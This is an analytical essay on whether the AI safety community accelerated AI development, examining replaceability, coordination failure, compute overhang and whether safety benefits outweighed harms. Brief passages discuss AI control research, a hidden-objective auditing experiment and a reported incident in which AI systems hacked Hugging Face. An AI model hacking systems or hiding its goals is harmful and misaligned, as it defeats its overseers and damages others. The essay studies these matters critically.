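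80,000 Hours gave several reasons why the possibility of a replacement might not much reduce the effect of taking a job. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. The person it chose is probably better than the runner-up, and the runner-up can now work somewhere else. If an AI company hires a gifted engineer who worries about safety, it gets a better engineer than it would otherwise have had, and the engineer it turned down may join a rival. Someone from the organisation later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that when more people want to be doctors, employers usually hire more doctors, though less than one extra for each additional person who wants to be one.

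The organisation admitted that it had sometimes presented too simple a view and had used it "as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs". In July 2015, five months before OpenAI launched, it published an apology for not correcting this sooner. Effective altruists who later joined AI companies because of the simple argument did so after its best-known promoter had withdrawn it, although they may not have known that.

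80,000 Hours also wondered whether it would have been better not to draw attention to replaceability at all. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on Glover's essay, explains the general worry. If people believed they could do terrible things whenever it made no difference, they would use bad arguments to talk themselves into a lot of terrible behaviour. Ngo thinks this is roughly what happened inside the AGI companies.

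### When everyone gives the same reply

Suppose four teams of people who fear AI are working towards the same result. Team A would reach it in year 0, B in year 1, C in year 2 and D in year 3. An outsider who doesn't care about safety would reach it in year 4.

If only A abstains, B gets there a year later. If only B, C or D abstains, there is no delay, because A still succeeds in year 0. But if all four abstain, the world has to wait four years for the outsider.

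B, C and D can each say truthfully that they made no difference, and A can say that it made only a year's difference. If each team thinks it is equally likely to be in any position, it will expect to delay the result by just three months if it abstains. All four might reasonably decide that three months isn't worth the sacrifice, and together they would bring the result forward by four years.

Ngo raises a strong objection to this reply. He argues that the rivals OpenAI's staff probably had in mind were often other safety-minded researchers with the same excuse, which he calls in *What just happened?* at the very least a "colossal coordination failure". The objection also applies to Altman's email. He wanted to beat Google, which owned DeepMind, and Shane Legg had been giving talks about the risk from AGI before he helped to found DeepMind.

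Derek Parfit made the general point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither shooter made a difference, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none on its own. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the example of the four teams, A alone could have prevented a one-year acceleration, but preventing a four-year one would have required all four teams to act differently.

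Economists often divide up a joint effect with a method called the Shapley value. We imagine the teams dropping out one at a time, record how much delay each departure adds, and average each team's figure over every possible order. D adds a year only if it is the last of the four to drop out, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so its share is three months. C's share is seven months, B's is 13 and A's is 25, for a total of 48. Other conventions for sharing responsibility would give different shares. But if each team counts only the delay it could have caused by dropping out alone, three of the four years are attributed to no one.

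If B can't influence the others, it gains nothing by stopping, however large the joint effect, so none of this proves that any one team should have abstained. The objection is stronger against the community as a whole, whose members knew one another, read the same forums and often took money from the same funder. Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, had proposed a coalition of AI laboratories in 2017. The community's members were far better placed than strangers to make an agreement, although nobody can say whether one would have lasted.

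The example also assumes that the teams work independently, which the real ones didn't. Geoffrey Irving took his experience of language models from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Suppose that B and C could succeed only by learning from A. If A abstained, D would be the next team to succeed, and A alone would have caused a three-year delay. A rival's success isn't good evidence that the work would have happened without you if the rival copied your work or hired the people you trained.

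The time gained by abstaining also depends on when the outsider would have succeeded. If that was six months after A, the four teams would have gained only six months even if all of them had abstained.

Ngo proposes that people decide as if they were choosing for many others as well as themselves. He argues that others may copy them, that people who think alike tend to choose alike, and that underestimating one's influence is more dangerous than overestimating it. He compares arguments about helping on the margin to a plan to invest in a stock market bubble and sell before it bursts. Both require predicting what other people will do when their decisions are linked to your own.

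Glover distrusted a similar rule, that we should ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If a country disarmed because it would be good if all countries did, one that hadn't might destroy it. Anthropic's defenders could say the same about a careful company that stops while careless ones continue. Part of this objection doesn't apply to Ngo's rule, since copying is a real effect that a company ought to count. But Ngo's rule gives no reason to expect that Facebook's researchers, who didn't share the community's fears, would have copied anyone's restraint.

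### How long the delay would have been

In October 2025 a writer on LessWrong imagined a world without the safety community's influence. In that world, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs still develop language models, but they treat them as office software and see no reason to make them enormous.

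In this story, developers first train a model with as much computing power as GPT-3.5 in 2025 and reach the size of GPT-4 in 2026, both about three years late. They then discover that bigger models work much better, and because computing has become cheaper in the meantime, they scale up quickly. By 2028 they have mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027. The delay has shrunk to about a year, and hardly anyone has prepared for what is coming.

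The writer said that none of this was evidence, and two of the story's assumptions make catching up easier. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic. This has nothing to do with AI safety, but it removes an obstacle to the late rush to scale. Companies in the story also train models the size of GPT-4 for millions of dollars instead of a hundred million or more. Cheaper chips alone wouldn't cut the cost that far in three years, so researchers must also have found much more efficient methods, even though companies had started investing far more slowly.

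One critic thought that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much like ours, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind. Philosophy classes already discussed thinking machines, the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. In this critic's view, the introductions Yudkowsky made sped up work that many others were already doing.

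The writer replied that people who make this argument treat technology as predetermined. The writer said that solar power made little progress for a couple of decades when there was no excitement or market for it, and that a field led by Microsoft and Facebook might not have concentrated on language models. The writer is right that a feasible technology can go undeveloped for years. But solar panels stayed expensive for a long time, while video game players kept paying for better graphics chips regardless of interest in AGI.

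Another critic suggested that companies selling artificial companions might have discovered large language models on their own. The writer answered that the best-known companion, Replika, began with an older kind of network that didn't scale well and soon switched to a model based on OpenAI's GPT-2.

A longer estimate came from an earlier discussion, in 2023, which began with Oliver Habryka's remark that the community had probably had a large effect on when AGI would arrive. A commenter who had dabbled in unusual AI projects for fun expected that the community had changed the start date of serious work on AGI much more than the end date. Even if the community had given the world a ten-year head start, he expected that a world without the community would reach AGI less than 48 months after ours. He argued that consumer graphics cards would have kept improving, so more people could have tried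 training a large model, until one of them got a result that impressed investors. Latecomers would then have made the easy discoveries faster because they had better hardware.

He said he would be wrong if progress had depended on a long series of ideas, each building on the last, because the latecomers would then have needed about as long as we did. He thought it had depended more on trying things at random and on better hardware. A similar list of ideas would be a good way to test this, but nobody in the discussion drew one up.

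One participant put the acceleration at about five years and was "very angry" about it. Another had assumed that people meant 10 to 40 years, and wasn't sure that a five-year acceleration would outweigh everything LessWrong had done to explain the alignment problem. A participant who seems to be Habryka replied that there was only about a 3% chance that the community had sped AI up by more than a decade.

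These guesses run from about six months to five years, and everyone who made them had some attachment to the community. They are compatible with Christiano's and Habryka's much smaller figures for ChatGPT, of between one and 16 weeks, because those figures concern one product. The longer estimates are for a world without the whole movement, including the introductions it made, its money and the scaling of GPT-3. If they are even roughly right, the claim that the same thing would have happened at the same time is wrong about the community as a whole, though it may be right about many of its members.

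### Whether outsiders were close behind

Falling costs are the best evidence that someone would have built large language models eventually. Ngo relies on them when he rejects Karen Hao's claim that such models could have come only from OpenAI. But we can't work out from falling costs alone how much later someone else would have built them.

Suppose a training run costs $8 million and the cost halves every two years. A company that will risk only $1 million on an unproven idea has to wait for three halvings, or six years. A company that will risk $4 million waits two years. People who expected AGI were willing to spend a great deal, and the delay depends on how much more they were willing to spend than everyone else.

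Google is the strongest candidate for an outsider that would have done it anyway. It had the transformer, and in 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, more than a year before ChatGPT. One participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and several other leading researchers would have worked on AI even if LessWrong had never existed. If these people and companies would have kept going, a delay of decades isn't believable.

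Other evidence suggests that the timing depended on a few people. DeepMind had money, talent and an explicit goal of building AGI, but it neglected language models until Irving arrived. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind's leaders had firm scientific views about which ideas mattered, while OpenAI's early models were more feats of engineering than of science. If DeepMind could miss the importance of scaling, a company less interested in AGI could have missed it for longer.

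Facebook's laboratory might have been slower still. Ngo notes that as late as 2024 Yann LeCun was saying that language models couldn't solve problems they hadn't been trained on. The company built large language models despite his doubts, but by then GPT-3 had shown what they could do, so we can infer little from its later speed about how fast it would have moved without that example.

Hao goes further, attributing the race to OpenAI's billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's drive, contacts and talent for raising money. She calls everything the company did "the opposite of inevitable". She has good evidence that OpenAI's path was unusual, but that doesn't rule out other paths. Her point about the company's reasoning is stronger. Amodei told her that OpenAI looked for systems that posed some of AGI's difficulties on a smaller scale, so that people could learn to handle them before AGI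 arrived. This is sensible preparation if AGI is coming regardless, but otherwise building such systems helps create the danger that people are preparing for.

Somebody would probably have built a comparable chatbot soon, but it is less certain that the public race would have started when it did. Google hadn't opened LaMDA to everyone when ChatGPT came out, and Ngo also gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. So two of the companies that OpenAI's staff might have had in mind as "someone else" were holding back in November 2022. Either might have changed its mind within months, but anyone at OpenAI who was certain that a rival would launch first was too confident.

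Ngo reports that Janus, an independent researcher, knew that language models do better if they write out their reasoning step by step, more than a year before the idea became mainstream. As he understands it, she didn't publicise this widely because she was worried about speeding up AI. Others found the technique anyway, so she was replaceable in the long run. But if her silence delayed its adoption at all, then even a replaceable person can slow progress. We can't tell how long any delay lasted, because nobody knows how quickly companies would have adopted the idea if they had heard it from her.

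### When the reply is sound

The reply is convincing when the person making it can say who else would have acted and roughly when, and can show that the other person wasn't relying on their work or waiting for them to go first. An ordinary engineer at a large AI company can often show this. If the company had other equally good applicants, and the one it would otherwise have hired didn't go to a competitor, the engineer has probably changed little. He should then be just as modest about the good he does there, unless he does something the other applicants wouldn't have done.

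Christiano partly meets the standard, because he accepted that RLHF would have come later without him and estimated the delay. But he named John Schulman's team as the one that would have developed it instead, and that team was itself partly motivated by safety, so the example may excuse Christiano but not the community.

The reply is a weaker defense for OpenAI's founders. Google was already trying to build AGI, which supports Altman's belief that somebody would continue without him. But he was proposing an additional company, and if Google didn't slow down in response, the reply can't excuse the extra competition. He would have to argue that the new company made the outcome safer, which is a claim about benefits and needs separate evidence.

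What people knew when they acted also matters. Christensen imagines an arms seller whose evidence suggests that nobody else will supply a regime, and who learns only after the sale that other suppliers had been offering the same weapons. The sale made no difference, but the seller had strong reasons not to make it. Christensen also imagines an official who approves a sale without looking at the evidence, which would have shown that the sale would make no difference. The official was right by luck, but still seems to have acted wrongly.

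Both cases bear on Ngo's charge about judgement. Someone who used this reply to justify launching ChatGPT should be able to say what they knew in November 2022 about their rivals' plans. For a job, 80,000 Hours recommended a simpler check in 2015, which is to ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you.

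## The reply that faster progress was not worse

Some defenders accept that the community sped AI up but deny that this made the world more dangerous. They mainly argue that early progress left later developers with less work to rush through. They also argue that language models are a relatively safe kind of AI, and that safety researchers needed real systems to study.

### How an overhang builds up

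An overhang is unused potential for progress. Suppose every government banned large training runs for ten years, while chips kept improving for other uses. When the ban ended, developers could use ten years of chip improvements at once, and AI might go from harmless to dangerous within months. If they had trained the largest models they could afford all along, each model would have been only somewhat better than the last, and people would have had longer to notice problems and respond.

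Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were already discussing overhangs in 2008. According to *What just happened?*, the idea was at first only a background consideration, and people later began to use it as a reason to make rapid progress.

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman favoured a gradual transition to AGI over a sudden one. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest future was one in which AGI came soon and takeoff was then slow. He argued that if AGI came soon, takeoff was more likely to be slow because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and he thought developers would also find it easier to coordinate. *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, quotes the passage.

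This puzzled one reader, because companies in 2023 were spending far less on computing than they could have. If AGI arrived while that was still true, they could quickly buy much more computing power for it. Another reader answered that Altman probably meant chips would be better later, so after a ten-year delay a superintelligence might run on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop. Waiting improves the chips but also brings spending closer to its limit, so Altman's argument works only if the improvement in chips matters more.

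Paul Christiano argued that if developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would then be more abrupt when they realised their mistake. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he also wrote that it would be much better if the training runs for AI that transforms the world cost $10 billion than if they cost $1 billion. A company that had just succeeded with $1 billion might easily raise $10 billion for its next model the following year, but one that had already spent $10 billion would need $100 billion for the same tenfold increase, which few could raise.

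Christiano took this reasoning further in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He thought the world would have been safer if people had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million, with a larger research community and more, though worse, computers. He argued that further progress would then have been harder to make and easier to regulate. But he thought acceleration in 2023 was probably harmful, partly because society was by then investing much more in understanding AI. He therefore offered the argument mainly as a defence of earlier work, and no longer believed that speeding up was good in general.

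### When early progress slows later progress

To see what the argument depends on, suppose we score AI systems so that at 6 points they misbehave in ways worth studying, and at 10 points they could take over the world. Better chips add one point a year. Developers can gain another four points from software tricks, which they will find if they look.

If developers start looking at once and find one trick a year, the score rises by two points a year. It reaches 6 in year 3 and 8 in year 4, when the tricks run out, and chips alone take it to 10 in year 6. If nobody looks until year 5, when the score is 5, rich companies might find all four tricks within a year, and the score would reach 10 in year 6. AI becomes able to take over in year 6 either way, but the early start gives researchers three years with systems worth studying instead of about ten months.

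This favorable result depends on chips improving at the same speed whatever developers do. If impressive early models attract investors, and chips add two points a year from year 4 as a result, the score reaches 10 in year 5. If the excitement makes the score rise by five points a year from year 3, it reaches 10 before the end of that year.

| Case | Reaches 6 points | Reaches 10 points | Time between |
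|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | Year 5.2 | Year 6 | 0.8 years |
| Early start, chips unaffected | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| Early start, investors speed up chips | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years |
| Early start, everything speeds up | Year 3 | Year 3.8 | 0.8 years |

Starting early always removes 2.2 years of preparation before AI reaches 6 points. If chips are unaffected, the world gets all of that time back later, when it has better systems to study. It gets back 1.2 years, a little over half, if investors speed up chips, and none if everything speeds up.

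Christiano put rough numbers on the same trade for language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day with very powerful systems would be worth about two days in 2023, because far more people would be working on the risks and could study failures in the laboratory. On these figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost now, so the trade breaks even. An estimate of 0.9 would make it clearly favorable, while an estimate of 0 would make it a pure loss. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, but he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding them up for the sake of safety.

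Conjecture objected that when progress is exponential, a small gain now has large effects later and can bring catastrophe significantly closer. But exponential growth alone doesn't increase the time lost. If capability doubles every year, a trick that makes today's systems 10% better brings every later milestone forward by about 50 days, however distant it is. The trick would bring milestones forward by more than that only if it also sped up later progress, for example by attracting investors or helping researchers build the next model.

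Conjecture's objection does show that the heavier burden of proof falls on those who say faster progress was not worse. Without some special reason to expect a later slowdown, speeding up progress by a day now permanently removes a day from the time left before AGI. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post about proposals to pause AI, similarly argues that a rebound after a pause counts against pausing only if it is so fast that alignment ends up further behind at the same level of capability than it would have been without the pause. The post calls this a second-order effect and argues that people should expect the first-order effect to be larger until they have looked at the details.

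### Which input stays scarce

The reply works only if something slows progress down later, which in the example is chips. Ngo complains that people in the community picked whichever input they wanted to speed up and assumed, often without saying so, that some other input would stay scarce. Some argued for faster algorithms, more investment or better public understanding of what AI could do. Others in AI safety worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, or considered starting a Europe-wide AI project because they liked European values. Ngo calls the result a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed bottleneck is always whatever safety people haven't yet found a reason to work on.

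Different people made these arguments, so each person may have been consistent, but the effects still add up. Christiano had stated in a footnote that speeding up everything by a day must bring powerful AI forward by exactly a day. If speeding up some inputs gains time, speeding up others must lose more than a day. He thought that faster software progress probably gained time and that more and better chips lost it. His defence of software research therefore depends on other people not rushing to make chips.

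Altman planned to do exactly that. Ngo remembers him arguing in person, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would help relieve a potential compute overhang. Ngo later heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous amounts of money for new chip factories, which convinced him that Altman had been lying. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI recalled saying "I told you so" when the company's investment in chips became known. On LessWrong, a reader of Altman's essay asked why anyone worried about an overhang would speed up chip production.

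Altman could reply that a company that immediately uses every new chip leaves none idle. But his argument depended on a limited supply of chips slowing later progress, and new factories would raise that limit. Another reader noticed that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 described postponing the model's release to reduce acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI should come soon. A third reader thought ChatGPT had made AGI come sooner and coordination harder. Altman's conduct is good evidence that concern about an overhang didn't guide him, but it doesn't refute the argument, which people with no plans to build chip factories also believed.

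Recent spending is stronger evidence against this reply. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of US real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025. Capital spending by five technology companies has also overtaken global investment in oil and natural gas production. It looks much more as if investors are speeding up chip production than leaving it unaffected. But the figures measure money, and one of Ngo's readers thought chipmakers were already at capacity, so more money wouldn't produce many more chips soon.

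Another reader argued that the rush for chips would have come whenever the race started, and would have been faster if it had started later. That could rescue the overhang argument, though the reader admitted that someone needed to work it out with numbers. A former believer in the argument doubted that progress would have been much faster if the excitement about language models had come four years later, even with four more years of better chips. If the price of computing halves every two years, a four-year delay cuts it to a quarter. That matters, but less than the tenfold increase in spending in Christiano's comparison.

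### If AI can improve itself without more chips

The most serious objection concerns a software-only singularity, a takeoff in which AI systems do the research that makes AI better, using chips that already exist. Each generation of AI finds better training methods, which produce a more capable generation, which finds better methods still. The chip supply can't be relied on to slow this down, because the improvements don't need new chips.

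Ngo says that many people in AI safety, including Christiano, now take the possibility of a software-only singularity seriously. If they are right, he argues, the work that people justified as a way to reduce the hardware overhang has directly hastened the singularity. He doesn't expect a software-only singularity himself, but he argues that nobody can consistently expect one and also rely on scarce chips to keep later progress slow.

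One commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument. He wrote that everyone had always agreed capabilities work would bring the singularity sooner, and that the claim was only that the singularity would take longer once it began. AI systems doing research need chips to run on and to test their ideas, so even a software-only singularity would go more slowly if it began when the world had fewer chips. The commenter mentioned a half-joking proposal to "cull the GPUs", the chips used for AI, to slow such a takeoff.

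This is a good reply, and it means an early start could give some protection even against a software-only singularity. But it depends on the world having few chips when the takeoff begins. Another commenter expected AI to start speeding up its own research before developers had used up the compute overhang, probably during the steepest growth in hardware spending, in the next two or three years. On that view, the efforts to use up the overhang were "approximately pessimally timed", because they made AI arrive sooner and helped start a boom that would supply it with chips when chips were most dangerous.

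Sam Marks, who defends alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Ngo on this point. He wrote that the overhang arguments seemed "bad or half-baked in retrospect", and thought the software-only objection showed this well. His agreement counts for more than a critic's would, because he disagreed with much of the rest of Ngo's essay and would benefit from a stronger defence of his field. However, he didn't discuss the reply about smaller stocks of chips. A reader who still thinks early progress may have slowed the takeoff expects to stay unsure until some time between AGI and superintelligence.

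### Language models as a safer route

Marks does accept another defence, that language models are safer than the AI people might otherwise have built. The main alternative was DeepMind's reward-seeking agents in simulated worlds. A language model, by contrast, learns a good deal from human writing about what people want before anyone gives it a goal.

Marks listed several ways things could have gone worse. Today's systems could cause a lot of havoc, but mostly don't. They roughly narrate their thoughts in ordinary language, so people can monitor them. They are also useful for tasks that nobody can score automatically, such as investigating how another AI behaved. He thinks this is probably largely because they are built from language models.

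Christiano had made a more specific case for language model agents. Such an agent breaks a task into steps that people can understand, and takes steps that a person would rate highly. It can also achieve a lot by using a fairly weak model many times, and he thought a weak model was less likely to deceive its developers than a powerful one trained end to end. He traced these ideas to posts he had written in 2015 and 2016, before the existence of any of the models they might be used to defend. His case is therefore a better answer to the charge of poor judgement than the overhang argument, whose best-known statements date from 2023, after ChatGPT.

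A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* disagreed, expecting developers to rely more on reinforcement learning in complicated environments than on readable steps, and suggested a bet. He has turned out at least partly right, since training agents this way is part of what worries Christiano in 2026. The narrated thoughts that Marks values show that Christiano was partly right too. But the advantage of starting with human writing may shrink as developers add more of the kind of training that language models were supposed to avoid.

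Even a lasting advantage wouldn't settle whether it was wise to hurry. Ngo argues that language models were a crucial bottleneck, so speeding them up directly advanced AI. If DeepMind's simulated worlds would have produced AGI at about the same time, replacing them with language models was a clear gain. If they would have taken 20 years longer, people who promoted language models got a less dangerous AI but gave up 20 years of preparation. DeepMind's virtual game-world Gaia, in which agents were to evolve as they hunted and ate one another, apparently came to nothing, which suggests that simulated worlds weren't close to producing AGI.

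### Systems to study and time to think

*What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help...*, a forum discussion, begins with the argument that building AI helps make it safe, because alignment researchers need to understand how AGI works and can't do that without more capabilities research. In his essay, Altman likewise says that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. He cites InstructGPT and ChatGPT as early examples of more steerable systems, though one LessWrong reader still wondered what the "best safety work" was.

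It is hard to dispute that researchers learn things from real systems that they couldn't learn from theory. They could do so whenever companies built those systems, and a commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that building them sooner doesn't give researchers more time with them. It would do so only if progress were slower afterwards, which is what the overhang argument claims. If that argument fails, the need for real systems is a reason to study each one carefully, and perhaps to wait before building the next, but not to build the first one early.

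Meanwhile, the world loses years of possible work on the problems that are hardest to think about and least useful to companies. Extra researchers can't always make up for the lost time. Ten people working for ten years and 100 people working for one year both do 100 years of work. But if a theory needs eight discoveries that each take a year and depend on the one before, only the smaller group can finish it. The commenter thought that even failed research would help, because people would know which ideas not to try when real systems arrived.

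Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to come later, when researchers could study systems much closer to being dangerous. MIRI's lack of success with theory gives this view some support. He also expected AI systems to do much of the research. That makes later time more valuable, but he thought it also made that time harder to recover, so he didn't count it as an argument for either side.

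The reply also assumes that developers will use the later time well. Altman wrote that they might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compared this to an oil company that promises to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite future point but won't stop pumping oil now. He worried that such a company would keep waiting for a final proof of the crisis that never came. One researcher told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Researchers now had GPT-3 and ChatGPT to study, and they still couldn't fully explain how AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, worked.

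## The reply that the good outweighs the harm

A defender can accept that the community sped AI up, and that this was dangerous, and still believe the community left the world better off. The people who helped build the companies also started much of the research on making AI safe, trained many of the researchers, and persuaded company leaders and politicians that AI might cause a catastrophe. If that good outweighs the harm, the balance premise is false and the net-harm charge fails.

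### Counting the companies as results

In March 2026 Asya Bergal published a long defence of capacity-building, or recruiting and training people to work on a problem. She works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Her basic argument is that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI risk nearly doubles what you could achieve alone.

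A commenter replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, results of capacity-building too. The commenter wasn't sure the three companies should count, but thought that if they did, capacity-building had probably been "strongly net negative to date".

Oliver Habryka answered that anyone who counts the harms that broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. The community has a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and it is one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thought this could outweigh the harm from the acceleration, though he still found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was negative.

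Bergal was more optimistic. She doubted that the movement had sped AI up enough to lose the world much useful time, and thought that without it people would be facing the risks "more blindly and with less time to usefully prepare". Extra time is only useful to people who know what to prepare for. Suppose that with the movement, people begin preparing in 2010 and AI becomes dangerous in 2030. Without it, AI becomes dangerous in 2033, but nobody starts preparing until 2025. The world without the movement then has eight years to prepare instead of 20. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, the story of a world without the movement, describes a similar lack of preparation.

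The early years may not be worth much, though. If 100 people work on the problem each year before 2025 and 10,000 each year after, the 15-year head start provides 1,500 person-years of work, while three more years at the end would provide 30,000. Bergal could still be right if those 10,000 people would never have joined the field without the first 100.

She rightly judged the harm and the good against the same imagined world. But she estimated the size of both by intuition, and her job is to fund capacity-building.

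Habryka added that he thinks some capacity-building is extremely good and some extremely bad. Roughly, the good kind puts people where they have reason to help others understand what is happening, and the bad kind puts them where they have reason to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves. If he is right, doing more good than harm overall wouldn't justify everything the community did. For example, Yudkowsky could have written all his essays without introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel.

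### One baseline for both sides

Habryka was asking for harms and benefits to be traced equally far. A critic might trace an introduction to the company it helped to fund, the models the company built and the money those models attracted. The critic should also trace it to the safety team the company hired, the papers the team wrote and the later research that used them. Someone who traces one side three steps and the other only one can reach almost any conclusion.

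Harm and benefit also need the same baseline, meaning that we measure both against a single imagined world. Suppose dangerous AI arrives at date A and adequate safety methods at date S, and that without the accused they would have arrived at dates A′ and S′. The accused changed the time to spare by:

(S′ − S) − (A′ − A)

This is how much sooner they made safety arrive, minus how much sooner they made danger arrive. A′ and S′ must come from the same imagined world.

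Suppose that without the accused, and with nobody taking their place, AI would have come 40 months later and adequate safety methods 20 months later. A defender says that 90% of the acceleration would have happened anyway, which leaves four months of harm. If he doesn't discount the safety research in the same way, he can report a net gain of 16 months. If he does, only two months of benefit remain, and the result is a net loss of two months.

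| What would have happened anyway | AI brought forward | Safety brought forward | Change in time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 months | 20 months | −20 months |
| 90% of the acceleration only | 4 months | 20 months | +16 months |
| 90% of the safety research only | 40 months | 2 months | −38 months |
| 90% of both | 4 months | 2 months | −2 months |
| 90% of the acceleration, 50% of the safety research | 4 months | 10 months | +6 months |

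A critic who deducts 90% from the safety research alone makes the opposite mistake and calculates a loss of 38 months from the same history.

The rule requires the same imagined world for both the good and the harm, but not the same percentage. Many companies wanted better AI and few wanted to study how it might take over, so safety research may well have been harder to replace. With these figures, the defender is right as long as less than 80% of the safety research would have happened anyway. But he has to give a reason for his percentage and can't just assume it is zero.

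In *AMA Paul Christiano alignment researcher*, a 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano considered how his research might prove bad for the long-term future. He thought that for people who make a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is usually far more important than the chance that it does harm. But work that doesn't matter can do harm if it also speeds up AI. If 90% of both the safety research and the acceleration would have happened anyway, the research hardly matters, so even a small acceleration outweighs it.

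People can apply the rule correctly and still disagree about which world to imagine, as Lukas and Tom did in the comments on *What just happened?*. Tom thought that if everyone in the community had refused to do capabilities research, alignment would be further ahead at today's level of capability. He argued that most of Anthropic's staff would have been working on alignment, whereas he roughly estimated that 90% of them work on capabilities.

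Lukas objected that by this standard one could accuse effective altruists of harming animals, because animals would be better off if nobody had left animal welfare to work on AI. He thought alignment was further ahead than it would have been if the community had never existed. Tom agreed it was implausible that alignment would be further ahead without the community, but still thought the community had plausibly done worse than it would have with nearby, obvious alternatives.

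Lukas's baseline is the right one for assessing the charge that the safety community did net harm. Tom's is better for the charge that its members showed poor judgement, because that depends more on what else they could have done.

### Who would have paid for interpretability

Defenders often count interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, among the movement's achievements. Chris Olah, who was part of the community before he co-founded Anthropic, more or less started the main branch of this research. Even Ngo admires his early work. The dispute is over how much of this research companies would have funded without the movement.

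A sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that AI companies would have done interpretability research anyway, because customers don't want a black box. In a LessWrong discussion on *ceselder's Shortform*, one participant made a similar argument about alignment research generally, saying that customers want a product that follows instructions and doesn't leak their personal details, so companies have good commercial reasons to make one. Another participant replied that this is only partly true, and that neither interpretability nor work to stop AI from scheming is likely to make AI more profitable.

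*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on technical safety from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about improving human feedback, which also makes products more useful. Interpretability came second with 24%. A company might fund interpretability research to impress the public or to satisfy rules that require AI to explain its decisions, so the figure doesn't show why the companies did it. The study also covers only companies whose founders worried about AI risk, so it can't compare them with companies whose founders didn't.

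Someone replying to the sceptic attempted that comparison with a quick search for citations of recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came out ahead of OpenAI, which was far ahead of every other company. If customers' dislike of black boxes were enough to motivate this research, we would expect more of it from companies such as Microsoft and Meta. The evidence is rough, and people could argue about which papers to include, but it suggests that the movement made a difference. However, a defender who uses this evidence is crediting the movement for the three companies' work, and must also accept that the movement is responsible for their share of the acceleration.

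Defenders have a better example in AI control, which tries to keep an AI from doing damage even if it has the wrong goals. Redwood Research, a non-profit that grew out of the community, pioneered it. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the three companies. The companies may have done unpublished work on it, but they weren't competing to publish first.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, explains how safety research can achieve less than it seems to. Suppose a company would spend $10 million on making its models reliable, because that is what reliability is worth to it. If a charity pays for $4 million of the same work, the company can spend $6 million and get the same result, so the charity has funded useful research without increasing the total amount.

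The post also describes a less obvious version of this problem, in which safety work prevents minor accidents that would have frightened companies and governments into doing more. Its example is a recent incident in which OpenAI's AI systems hacked the company Hugging Face, which gave AI companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. The post argues that they previously had little commercial reason to work on anything relevant to human survival. This helps defenders of earlier research, since companies were less likely to have done that work themselves, but makes similar research harder to justify now.

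Even if the movement deserves the credit for interpretability, we also need to know how useful interpretability is. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. But one of the successful teams wasn't allowed to use the main interpretability tool and found the answer by searching the training data. The sceptic compared the experiment to killing cancer cells in a petri dish.

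### Marks and Ngo

The most careful discussion of the premise that the good outweighs the harm was between Ngo and Sam Marks of Anthropic in August 2026. Marks accepted that he should change his work if choices like Christiano's had made things worse, and said he wouldn't try to argue that this time would be different. But he didn't think it was obvious whether those choices had made things worse.

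Marks didn't think acceleration alone could settle the matter. Many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so progress on alignment will nearly always help companies sell AI. Anyone who refuses to do research that might have this effect will have very little alignment research left to do.

He also listed ways today's AI could be worse, such as causing much more havoc or reasoning in a form that nobody can read. A commenter on *What just happened?* objected that he was imagining a world in which nobody aligns the models but companies release them just as quickly. "If you can't align a model you can't deploy it," the commenter wrote, and a company that can't release its models has less money to develop the next ones.

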